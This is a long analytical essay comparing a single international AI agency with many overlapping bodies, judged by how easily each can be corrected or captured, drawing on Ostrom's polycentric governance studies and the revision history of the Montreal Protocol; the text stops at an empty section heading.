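# One international AI agency or many overlapping bodies: which is easier to correct and which is easier to capture

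## The two arrangements and the questions asked of them

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, standards and institutions through which states try to manage a technology built by a handful of companies and used almost everywhere. Broadly, governments can either give one international body authority over the field or leave it to many institutions with overlapping tasks and no common head. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have called for a single body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper from the think tank Brookings, records those calls but argues that consolidation would be premature and that the present spread of efforts is a strength. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without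 an Architect?*, is more critical of the present spread, describing it as fragmented, unevenly representative and mostly non-binding.

Some of the rules written for AI now will be wrong, so it matters how easily people can correct them later. Companies, governments and the officials who run international bodies also have reasons to use those bodies for their own ends. A design that protects well against one of these dangers may not protect well against the other.

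### Regimes, agencies and regime complexes

Political scientists use the word *regime* for the principles, rules and decision procedures that states follow in one area of international relations. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, take their definition from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who added that the expectations of governments and others converge around these principles and rules. A regime is therefore broader than a treaty or an organisation. The trade regime, for example, includes the World Trade Organization (WTO), the agreements under it, and the principle that a member should treat all other members equally.

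A *single agency* is one international body with authority over an issue. A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with the same issue, with no overall hierarchy among them. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor 2004) coined the term to describe how plant genes came to be governed. For most of history, anybody could take seeds or a cutting from a plant, and nobody owned the genes. The genes became valuable in the twentieth century, especially once biotechnology arrived. Seed and drug companies wanted patents on what they bred or extracted, and governments of countries rich in wild plants wanted a share of the proceeds. Rules and practices developed in five places: a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the WTO's agreement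 on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The negotiations ran on different timetables and were dominated by different actors. A rule agreed in one forum did not bind the others, and governments had no agreed ranking to determine which rule to obey when two conflicted.

Raustiala and Victor expected four things of any regime complex. Rules already in force narrow what negotiators can write next. Governments and companies go *forum shopping*, which means they choose, move to or create the institution most likely to give them the answer they want. Legal inconsistencies accumulate at the boundaries between institutions. And because reopening one negotiation tends to involve several others, diplomats write vague rules, let governments work out solutions in practice, and later revise the formal text to match what worked. If Raustiala and Victor are right that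 practice comes before text, a regime complex can change course without anyone amending a treaty, and it may be hard to tell afterwards who changed it.

Chesterman notes that scholars have since argued over whether the absence of hierarchy belongs in the definition. That criterion is worth keeping here because a hierarchy determines who can decide between two conflicting rules.

Actual arrangements lie on a scale. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, put fully integrated institutions with comprehensive, hierarchical rules at one end and collections of institutions with no identifiable core and few or no links at the other. Two types fall between these ends. Nested regimes, which are closer to the integrated end, have a core and a partial hierarchy, while regime complexes have loosely connected parts and no overall architecture. *Governance Fragmentation*,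 an analysis of the concept, treats both endpoints as politically unrealistic. Trade is fairly close to the integrated end, and environmental policy is well towards the other. For AI, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a 2025 mapping in which Geith and colleagues counted more than a hundred institutions, with no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour.

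Where an issue falls on this scale is only partly a matter of choice. Keohane and Victor expect a comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful players want similar things across a broad issue, and a regime complex when their interests diverge. They explain climate policy this way. Historical comparisons can therefore mislead. If single agencies tend to appear where the great powers already agree, a central body that corrects its mistakes smoothly may do so because of that agreement rather than its design. Likewise, a regime complex may get stuck because the powers disagree rather than because of how it is designed.

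### Why "fragmented" and "polycentric" are different claims

The word *polycentric* is meant to describe overlapping institutions that work together rather than merely coexist. It entered the study of government through an argument about American cities. Reformers saw the many separate local governments of a metropolitan area as a "crazy-quilt pattern" and an "organized chaos", phrases that Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) collected. The reformers wanted to merge these governments into larger units, ideally with a single dominant centre, an arrangement the article calls "Gargantua".

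Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren observed, in a passage quoted in McGinnis's *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016), that many formally independent centres of decision can still form a system. The centres do so to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and run things jointly, or have a central mechanism for resolving disputes. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren considered it an empirical question whether a given set of centres behaves this way.

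Eleven years later, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded in *Polycentricity* that the article had "seriously neglected" the general system of rules within which the independent parts adjust to one another. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who as far as Ostrom knew was the first to use the word "polycentricity", had stressed this element. Traders in a market, for example, can pursue private advantage and respond to one another only because a law of property and contract applies to them all. Ostrom also restated what a polycentric system needs to perform efficiently: units whose size matches the reach of the problems they handle, cooperation among units where joint action is beneficial, and a further arrangement for resolving conflicts between them.

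*Polycentric governance* means many independent centres of decision that take account of one another and adjust under some shared rules. A regime complex need not be polycentric, because it may lack such rules. Two American cities in a dispute can go to court under a common constitution, whereas Raustiala and Victor found no agreed way of ranking the rules on plant genes. McGinnis calls a system *fragmented* when several authorities have overlapping responsibilities. It becomes *proto-polycentric* when those authorities adjust to each other and devise new arrangements together, and fully polycentric only if order and efficiency result. Overlapping authorities that cannot coordinate to any appreciable degree are not polycentric. In the lecture *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (2016), McGinnis judged that existing global governance fell well short of the polycentric ideal.

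The distinction matters because people who defend overlapping institutions often rely on the good reputation of polycentric ones. McGinnis reports the political theorist Paul Dragos Aligica's view that the ability to correct errors may be the most attractive property of polycentric governance. Elinor Ostrom's field studies of police, water and fisheries supply much of the evidence for the wider theory. Anyone who uses that evidence to defend today's AI bodies has to show that those bodies adjust to one another. McGinnis also lists ways real polycentric systems go wrong, including built-in inequalities, a bias towards small changes and failures to coordinate. Citizens may struggle to work out which official to blame for a bad result.

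Vincent Ostrom had two objections to the single centre that bear directly on correction and capture. The first is that central decision-makers become overloaded and subordinates slant their reports to please superiors, so the people with the power to fix a mistake may be the last to hear of it. The second is that if one body makes, applies and alters the rules, nobody else can make it follow them. Ostrom's answer, taken from Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, was to give several bodies the means to check each other.

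I would not carry the enforcement argument over whole to international agencies, but that is a judgement about degree.

Such agencies have no police and depend on member states for funding, so they are very different from the sovereign Ostrom had in mind. Mutual checks also have a drawback, since a veto can block a good amendment as easily as a bad one.

### Six considerations for and against a central AI body

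Cihon and colleagues were the first to use the history of other regimes to ask whether AI governance should be centralised. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and take no position on what a central body would regulate. Of their six considerations, political power is the clearest argument for centralising. The WTO is so powerful that drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its institutions have fought over jurisdiction and sometimes pursued contradictory policies. But the WTO example also shows a drawback for correction, because the power that made trade rules effective discouraged people elsewhere from dealing with the rules' side effects.

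A central body is also more efficient and easier to participate in. Every additional institution means more travel, more reports and another secretariat. This burden is heaviest for poor states and civil society groups, which cannot send people to every meeting. In AI, each institution must also hire from the same small pool of machine-learning specialists.

Slowness and brittleness count against centralising. To show how slowly large institutions come together, Cihon and colleagues cite two rounds of tariff negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut; in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Both rounds took place under the same central trade agreement, so the figures are better evidence about the effect of the number of parties than about the effect of centralisation. The argument about brittleness is stronger.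 A central body handles many issues together, and the features that keep it stable can stop it from adapting, as happened when the International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s. A regime complex would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once.

The trade-off between *breadth and depth* also counts against a central body. An agreement with stricter rules tends to attract fewer members, and the main attraction of a central body is that it would have both strict rules and many members. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The states that lead in AI are among the most likely to resist strict international rules. Separate agreements on separate questions might let them accept some and refuse others.

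Forum shopping can do harm or good. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum too, and their move led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. A well-designed central body could deter forum shopping, but it would deter the useful kind along with the harmful kind. Policy coordination also depends on design. A single body can prevent conflicting mandates, but separate institutions sometimes organise themselves, as when scattered trade agreements coalesced into the WTO over decades.

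Cihon and colleagues do not favor either arrangement in general. They conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They worry about a body that neither works nor collapses, and so blocks better efforts. They suggest periodic renegotiation, expansion by modules, and *sunset clauses*, which end a rule or body on a set date unless members renew it. In the meantime, they expect fragmentation to persist and want somebody to monitor whether the institutions are contradicting each other, coordinating, and filling gaps. *Fragmentation and the Future*, the journal version, applies the framework to machines that could outperform human workers at every task and keeps the same conclusion.

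The framework lays out trade-offs and illustrates them with historical examples. It does not measure how often central bodies turn out badly, or weigh one consideration against another. The paper also acknowledges that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only add a layer to an existing power struggle. Chesterman makes a similar criticism of Maas's later work, arguing that talk of what "we" should build overlooks the fact that states and AI companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them towards a common end.

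### Correction and capture

*Correction capacity* is the ability of later decision-makers to notice a mistake in the rules, agree on a change, put it into force and have it followed. Each step can fail on its own. Officials may hide the mistake or lack the expertise to see it. Under a *consensus rule*, by which a decision passes only if no member formally objects, one unwilling government can prevent agreement. An agreed change may still take years to gain legal effect. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The United States never ratified it and developing countries had no obligations under it, so Keohane and Victor call its practical effect narrow. *Lock-in* occurs when change becomes very difficult or impossible, so the arrangement persists whether or not it is good.

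All this matters especially to people not yet born, who will live under the rules but cannot vote, negotiate or object when others found the institution. The founders also choose when they know least. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are uncertain, and harder to control by the time its risks are clear. Early choices can also shape later agreements. Cihon and colleagues trace the habit of setting targets and timetables from a treaty on air pollution to the ozone treaty, then to Kyoto and the pledges that countries make under the Paris Agreement. Founders can leave later generations the power to revise their decisions. How far founders may rightly bind those generations is a separate moral question.

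*Capture* means steering a public body away from its purpose and towards the interests of a company, an industry, a state or its own staff. A company might obtain lenient standards, a powerful state might use the body against rivals, and staff might protect their budget and mandate after these are no longer needed. Cihon and colleagues see the danger under both arrangements. A central body makes lobbying cheaper because lobbyists have only one place to go, and they cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Overlapping bodies favour whoever can afford to send representatives to all of them. In AI that means the largest companies and the richest states, so dividing authority among many bodies may change who captures them without making capture less common.

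An arrangement whose rules are easy to change can still be captured, because officials who can quickly repair a rule can just as quickly weaken it for a company. A fair comparison of past regimes therefore needs the same facts about each: how somebody noticed the mistake, who could change the rule, how long the change took, who could block it, and who gained influence and how.

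## Ostrom's studies of police, water and fisheries

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist behind much of the evidence for polycentric governance, began by asking whether many separate local governments serve a city worse than one large one, a question her husband Vincent and his co-authors had left open in 1961. Several American commissions of the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that they did and wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Some proposals would have left 300 or 400 departments in the country.

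In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, Ostrom looked for the commissions' evidence and found mostly assertion. In 1967, for example, a presidential task force reported that Nashville's metropolitan police handled most criminal cases from the first call, even in towns with their own police. It based this on an interview with the metropolitan police chief. When researchers surveyed one of those towns, Berry Hill, in 1973, 98 of 106 respondents named the town's own police as the only force responsible. The researchers then rode along with Berry Hill officers and saw them patrol beyond the town line, where they sometimes answered calls for the metropolitan force.

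### Small and large police departments

Ostrom and her colleagues began their own comparisons in 1970, and *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes the results. The first study compared three small towns bordering Indianapolis with adjacent city neighbourhoods that had similar housing, incomes and residents. Each town had 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 police officers, while the Indianapolis force, which policed the neighbourhoods, had more than 1,100. The researchers asked households in both areas about crimes they had suffered and how the police had treated them. They preferred surveys to police records because a department can make its own figures look better, for instance by persuading a suspect to admit to extra crimes in return for a lighter charge.

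The large force did no better than the small ones on any measure. Its residents suffered more crimes, got help less often, waited longer for a response and saw less follow-up. The cost comparison was less clear, because the towns spent about a fifth more per resident ($12.76, against an estimated $10.72 in the city neighbourhoods) but got a better service.

Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville gave similar results on service. In Chicago the researchers compared two poor black villages, which relied heavily on part-time officers, with three similar city neighbourhoods. The city spent about 14 times as much per resident on policing, but its residents were no more likely to report good experiences.

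A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods in St. Louis complicates the earlier findings. The table gives the share of neighbourhoods that did better than average on each measure.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| Many residents received police help | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Many residents called the response very rapid | 33% | 79% | 9% |
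| Many residents rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Few residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Medium-sized departments did best on several measures, while the two largest forces had the lowest rates of mistreatment. The smallest size class had only nine neighbourhoods and the largest had eleven, so one or two cases can change a percentage a lot. Still, the results don't support the idea that the smallest department is always best.

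*Policing Metropolitan America* (Ostrom, 1977) examined how 1,454 police agencies in 80 metropolitan areas worked together. Where two agencies patrolled the same area, they usually divided it by time of day, type of road or type of person served. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across boundaries. Small departments also put a larger share of their officers on patrol. At 10 p.m., the median department with 5 to 10 officers had fewer than 2,400 residents per officer on patrol, while the median department with more than 150 officers had more than 4,200. The report cautioned that this did not prove that small departments protected people better, since nobody had yet shown what the extra patrols achieved.

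Ostrom (1976) explained in *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale* that most police departments spend 80 to 90% of their budgets on staff. A force that patrols more streets has to hire more officers and add layers of command. A crime laboratory, by contrast, has to buy expensive equipment whatever its caseload, so each analysis becomes cheaper as the caseload grows. In 1976 Ostrom expected laboratories to gain from size but had seen no measurements. The later police evidence favours a mixture of sizes. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that efficiency in the 80 areas was higher where many agencies did the direct work, and also where only a few producers handled radio communication and laboratory analysis.

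Ostrom's 1976 paper also argues that having several police forces in a city helps protect against capture, because an outside force can investigate corruption. With only one force, the people who receive a complaint may be part of the corruption. She gave then-recent scandals in large professional departments as examples but did not count cases to test the argument.

These studies measured the quality of service at one moment, not how long each kind of department took to change a bad rule. They do suggest why a small department might notice its mistakes sooner, since its officers and chief deal directly with the people they serve. In Ostrom's account of cities, dissatisfied residents can also move to another town, and a town can replace one supplier of services with another. These two mechanisms work poorly across national borders, where a company can usually move more easily than a citizen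 can and may be looking for weaker rules.

### Groundwater and irrigation

Ostrom's earliest fieldwork was on a coastal groundwater basin in California. Private companies and public utilities were pumping water out of the basin faster than it refilled, and seawater was moving in. Each user had a reason to keep pumping as long as the others did. Water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents argued about who was to blame in court, before the legislature and in a private association that met monthly. Eventually they asked citizens to support a special district to replenish the basin.

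These users worked out much of the solution themselves, which many economists of the time thought people in their position could not do. But they had the help of a court and a legislature that all of them had to obey, the kind of shared framework that Vincent Ostrom thought a polycentric system needs.

The irrigation studies in Nepal come closer to a direct comparison of central and local control. Farmers built and ran some systems, and government agencies ran others. The political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared the systems' physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end in different seasons, and the crops produced. After allowing for environmental differences, Lam found that the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three. The result held when colleagues expanded the data to 229 systems.

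Farmers near the head of a canal can take what they want first, so the amount of water that reaches the far end helps show whether they have captured the system. Farmer-run systems shared water more evenly, so the best-placed farmers had not simply bent the rules to suit themselves. The farmers met every year, made their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the agreement. A farmer with a dry field would notice a bad rule within a season and could raise it at the next meeting.

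Ostrom looked for particular rules that worked everywhere but found that successful groups used very different ones, so she turned to more general features of institutions that had lasted. For example, most people affected by a rule could take part in changing it, and punishments began small and grew for repeat offenders. The government also recognised the users' right to make rules, and where the resource was part of a larger system, local bodies sat inside larger ones. In a later review of more than 100 studies, about two-thirds supported her list of features.

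### The warnings about Newfoundland cod

The collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland is Ostrom's clearest case of a central body missing a mistake that people closer to the problem had seen. She describes it in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a background paper for the World Bank. Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans relied on a model of how the stock renewed itself. In the late 1980s, local fishers questioned the model and predicted that the cod would soon collapse. The government refused to listen and assured doubters that the model was correct. In 1992 the stock collapsed and the government stopped the fishing, which did great harm to the villages that depended on it.

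The fishers noticed the mistake but had no power to change the rule. That power belonged to the department, which would have had to admit that its own model was wrong. Ostrom cites an independent review, written for the fisheries minister in 1990, as evidence of the model's flaws. Criticism had therefore reached the minister two years before the collapse, so a better channel for information would not have been enough by itself.

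This case is limited evidence, because Ostrom tells it in one paragraph and does not say how often fishers had given false alarms. Her other examples from the sea also point in different directions. When European Union politicians set the 2007 quota for eastern Baltic cod, they ignored central experts, an international scientific body that had urged them to allow no catch for a year. But after the 1982 Law of the Sea conference gave coastal states control of waters out to 200 nautical miles, many governments paid to expand their fishing fleets, so moving authority down from the international level put more fish stocks in danger. In all these cases, whoever set the catch could ignore people with better information.

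### From local resources to the climate

In the World Bank paper, Ostrom used this research to dispute the common inference that a problem with global effects needs a global solution before anyone else can usefully act. The inference is supported by the standard theory of collective action, which predicts that each person, company and country will wait for the others unless an outside authority makes them all act, because everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they help protect it. Ostrom argued that this theory had already failed to predict what many groups of farmers, fishers and forest users did.

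She then argued that cutting emissions brings benefits at several scales, so people with a private reason to cut them can act without waiting for a treaty. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, people who cycle to work become healthier, and a city that cleans up its traffic and power plants gets cleaner air. When Berkeley, California, offered $1.5 million to help owners pay for solar panels and efficiency improvements, applications used up the money within ten minutes.

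People accept a burden more readily when they believe others are accepting it too, and Ostrom thought small and medium-sized communities could build this trust more easily than a global agreement could. Laboratory experiments support her on small groups. In one series, eight players who could not talk overused a shared resource even more than the theory predicted. Once they could talk face to face they did much better, and groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers who faced an outside limit on their use of a forest, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection, took more than villagers who had no rule but could talk to each other. The same could happen under international agencies, many of which have strict rules on paper and few inspectors.

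Finally, because no one knows in advance which climate policies will work, Ostrom wanted many governments to try different ones, measure the results and copy what succeeded. All policies can contain errors, she wrote, but "without trial and error, learning cannot occur". She objected to relying on a single policy because people would have nothing to compare it with. But her argument depends on good measurement and on governments being willing to copy one another.

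Ostrom conceded four weaknesses. One is *leakage*. A factory may move to a country with weaker rules, or a logging ban in one forest may raise timber prices and encourage logging in another. Another is inconsistent policies, which can leave the makers of a new clean technology with too small a market in each place. Some governments and companies also free ride on others' efforts. Finally, projects that earn rewards for cutting emissions need competent people to certify the cuts, but she cited a study of 93 projects in which most of the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge. She also described how companies had gamed carbon credits.

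Ostrom saw a need for global climate policy, though readers sometimes take her to have rejected it. She wrote that her criticism of large governments was "not meant to challenge the need for global policies", and she blamed many current problems on the lack of effective international policy. She found both good policies and disasters at every scale. She objected to waiting for a global agreement and to relying on it alone.

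### A model of local and global punishment

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) supplies a formal model of a world with many institutions, which Ostrom's paper lacks. In the model, members of a population meet in small groups. Each starts with some money and can pay part of it towards the group's target. If too few pay, everyone in the group may lose what they have left, with a probability that represents the risk of a climate disaster.

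A member can free ride, contribute, or contribute and also pay towards an institution that fines free riders. In the local version, each group has its own institution, which works only if enough members of that group pay for it. In the global version, there is a single institution, which works only if enough people across the whole population pay for it. Members tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally change strategy at random.

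Local institutions produced widespread cooperation, and they helped most when the players thought the risk of disaster was low. A single global institution helped only slightly. A few committed members can start a local institution and quickly make free riding unprofitable around them, whereas supporters of a global institution get nothing for their payments until many others have joined.

This result depends on several assumptions. In the model, each group has its own target and its own disaster. The real atmosphere is shared, so a group that meets its target can still suffer because others missed theirs. The model also assumes that members are equally rich and powerful and that a free rider cannot refuse the fine, whereas in international politics the largest emitters are also the hardest to punish. The model helps explain how cooperation might begin, but it is of little use for studying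 correction, because its members never have to discover that the target was wrong.

### Whether the argument extends to AI

Some precautions in AI bring local benefits of the kind Ostrom had in mind. A company that stops its systems from leaking customers' data has a better product, and a state that protects a powerful model from theft protects its own advantage. Those rules may well spread without a central body. When safety means delaying a model or not building it, the developer gets no local benefit comparable to a lower heating bill. It bears the cost and loses ground to competitors, while the whole world shares the reduction in risk.

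Leakage could also do more damage with AI than with carbon emissions. Each tonne of carbon that one country avoids helps a little, even if other countries do nothing. But some AI dangers may be *weakest-link problems*, in which the least careful participant sets the level of protection for everyone. If one developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the other developers' caution does not undo the harm, and the harm may be too great for trial and error, which works only when people can survive the errors and learn from them.

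AI has one advantage over the climate when it comes to building trust. Millions of people and companies emit greenhouse gases, while only a handful of companies and states build the most capable models, so their representatives could fit in one room. But villagers who share a canal can see how much water their neighbours take and expect to live beside them for decades, whereas AI developers guard their secrets and may each hope to win a race. Ostrom's own evidence makes this secrecy a serious difficulty. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring mattered more for the condition of the forest than the level of trust and social ties within the group.

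Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, gives the best answer available to Ostrom's defenders. Cole, a legal scholar at the institute the Ostroms founded, admits that she never fully explained how her approach would build trust between states. He thinks frequent contact in small groups can build that trust, especially among working-level officials and away from the public posturing of global summits. In his account, trust comes from commitments that the parties can check at reasonable cost.

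His example is a working group that the United States and China set up in April 2013, when they were the two largest emitters and both were resisting global commitments. Within a few months it produced a modest agreement to phase down one family of greenhouse gases. In November 2014, after nine months of quiet talks, the two presidents announced national targets for the following decade and beyond. So rivals can build some trust without a central authority. Cole cautions that the targets were only pledges, that a later American president could reverse them, and that trust between negotiators does not always reach their leaders. He also concedes that existing research offers little insight into how the scale of communication affects international talks.

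Defenders of many overlapping bodies can add that Ostrom never wanted small units to do everything. In American cities, many police departments ran their own patrols but shared a few crime laboratories. National regulators might similarly apply their own AI rules while sharing the expensive work of testing the most dangerous systems.

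## The ozone treaty: a central regime built to be revised

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best evidence that a central regime can correct its own mistakes. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018) traces the treaty back to 1974, when two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in fridges, spray cans and foam, would destroy this layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer that opened over Antarctica every spring, but some of the main industries still opposed any controls.

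The treaty's 198 parties change its rules together at a yearly meeting, and no other body competes with that meeting over ozone. The regime is central, but it isn't much of an agency. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the meeting, prepares documents and collects the figures that governments report, but it has no inspectors.

The first version of the treaty was too weak. Article 2 of the 1987 text only required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But the negotiators expected to learn more, so they included a way to act on what they learned.

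### How governments change the rules

Under Article 6, governments must review the controls at least every four years and appoint panels of experts at least a year before each review. They can then change the rules in two ways.

An *adjustment* changes the controls on a chemical that the treaty already covers, such as by moving up the date when production must end. The current procedure is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and governments must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can pass it, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after official notice, without new ratification. A government that could not accept it would have to leave the treaty.

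In practice the parties have passed every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of losing a vote probably discourages governments from holding out. The 1987 rule, which governments replaced in 1990, required a majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. This gave a few large economies something close to a veto.

An *amendment* adds a new chemical or changes how the treaty works, and it binds only the governments that ratify it. By default, an amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, under Article 9 of the parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention. In 1990, the parties asked for a review of this procedure to speed it up (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/16*). They have also avoided the two-thirds requirement by writing lower thresholds into the amendments themselves.

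Governments agreed on both kinds of change, adjustments and an amendment, in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the *Adjustments* (1990). The amendment did not take effect until August 1992.

The table shows the main revisions, with dates from the Ozone Secretariat's lists of *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* and *Amendments*. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) destroy less ozone than CFCs, and manufacturers used them as a temporary replacement. Methyl bromide is a pesticide.

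| Year | Adjustments (bind all parties) | Amendment (binds those that ratify) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Developed countries to end CFC use by 2000 instead of halving it | Adds two solvents and creates a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Brings the end of CFCs forward to 1996 | Adds HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| 1995 | Developed countries to end methyl bromide use by 2010 | None |
| 1997 | Brings that date forward to 2005 | Requires licences for trade in the chemicals |
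| 1999 | Cuts extra production meant for developing countries | Adds another chemical and limits HCFC production |
| 2007 | Developing countries to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030 instead of 2040 | None |
| 2016 | None | Adds hydrofluorocarbons |
| 2018 | Allows a few small uses of HCFCs to continue | None |

Most of these changes made the rules stricter as the science improved, and by 2026 governments had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. But the 2018 adjustment loosened a control slightly, so people who want exceptions can also use the fast procedure.

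### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete ozone, so manufacturers turned to them as CFCs and HCFCs went out of use. They are also strong greenhouse gases. Scientists already knew in the 1980s that refrigerants could warm the climate, but *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* explains that saving the ozone layer was urgent and the warming effect of HFCs seemed "low enough". Per kilogram, the CFC used in car air conditioners warmed the climate nearly eight times as much as the main HFC that replaced it. The original choice was therefore defensible, but it was a mistake to leave HFCs out of the treaty while demand for cooling grew.

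Velders, Fahey and colleagues gave the most important warning in *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing* (2009). They projected HFC use to 2050 from recent consumption, expected economic growth and the way rich countries had already replaced HCFCs. They projected that, without new rules, HFC emissions in 2050 would have 9 to 19% of the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions, and that most would come from developing countries. When governments corrected the treaty in 2007 to phase out HCFCs faster, they agreed to promote substitutes that were better for the climate but did not require them, so the correction pushed manufacturers towards HFCs sooner.

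Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and governments took seven years to agree. India, China and Brazil resisted at first, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait later helped delay formal talks. Opponents argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties, which put most of the duties on rich countries. They also worried about costs, patents on newer chemicals, and how well the replacements would work in very hot climates.

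The overlap between the ozone and climate regimes gave opponents a reason for delay, but it also gave supporters a better forum for controlling HFCs. The Kyoto Protocol already covered these gases, yet their use kept growing. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) points out that controls on production suited them better than the climate regime's limits on emissions. Taking HFCs to the ozone regime was forum shopping, and it served the purpose of both regimes. Resistance weakened after the United States and China agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, a deal Cole uses as an example of trust between rivals.

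Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), on 15 October 2016. A two-thirds majority could legally have adopted it sooner. But an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so outvoting those where demand for HFCs was growing fastest would have achieved little. Supporters instead won agreement by giving developing countries later deadlines. Developed countries began their cuts in 2019 and must reach 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan and several countries around the Gulf need not freeze theirs until 2028, and their last required cut is in 2047.

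The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. By October 2023, 155 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023), and by November 2025, 169 had. The head of the secretariat had urged the remaining parties to ratify by the tenth anniversary in October 2026, but by mid-November 176 of the 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from Kigali. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The correction took 15 years to get from the first proposal to the first fall in use, and governments will not finish it for another two decades.

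A funding shortfall may slow the rest. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million to help developing countries over the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money carried over. Their technical panel had estimated that these countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Governments were supposed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and their reports suggested that they had. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The most likely explanation was new, unreported production, probably in eastern Asia.

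The monitoring stations belonged to the American agency, not the treaty's secretariat, and a separate international network of scientists saw the same slowdown. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published admissions by Chinese foam makers that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The parties asked their expert panels to investigate, and the Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

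The breach went unnoticed for about five years, but emissions fell within roughly a year of scientists exposing it, without any change to the rules. The Chinese government had the power to close the factories and did not want to be the country that broke a successful treaty. The treaty's formal reporting had missed the breach because it relied on what governments knew and were willing to report. Scientists found it instead, so this part of the regime's success fits Ostrom's case for many centres at least as well as the case for one. The Newfoundland fishers had also noticed what officials missed, but the atmospheric scientists' evidence was harder to ignore because they had published measurements that other scientists could check.

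A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture that the climate regime once paid factories to destroy. Atmospheric measurements in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* showed emissions rising when reported cuts implied they should have almost stopped. The discrepancy remained in November 2026, when governments asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily. At the same meeting, they discussed new monitoring stations for regions that lack them, especially in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for countries that might host one.

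### Strawberry growers and chemical companies

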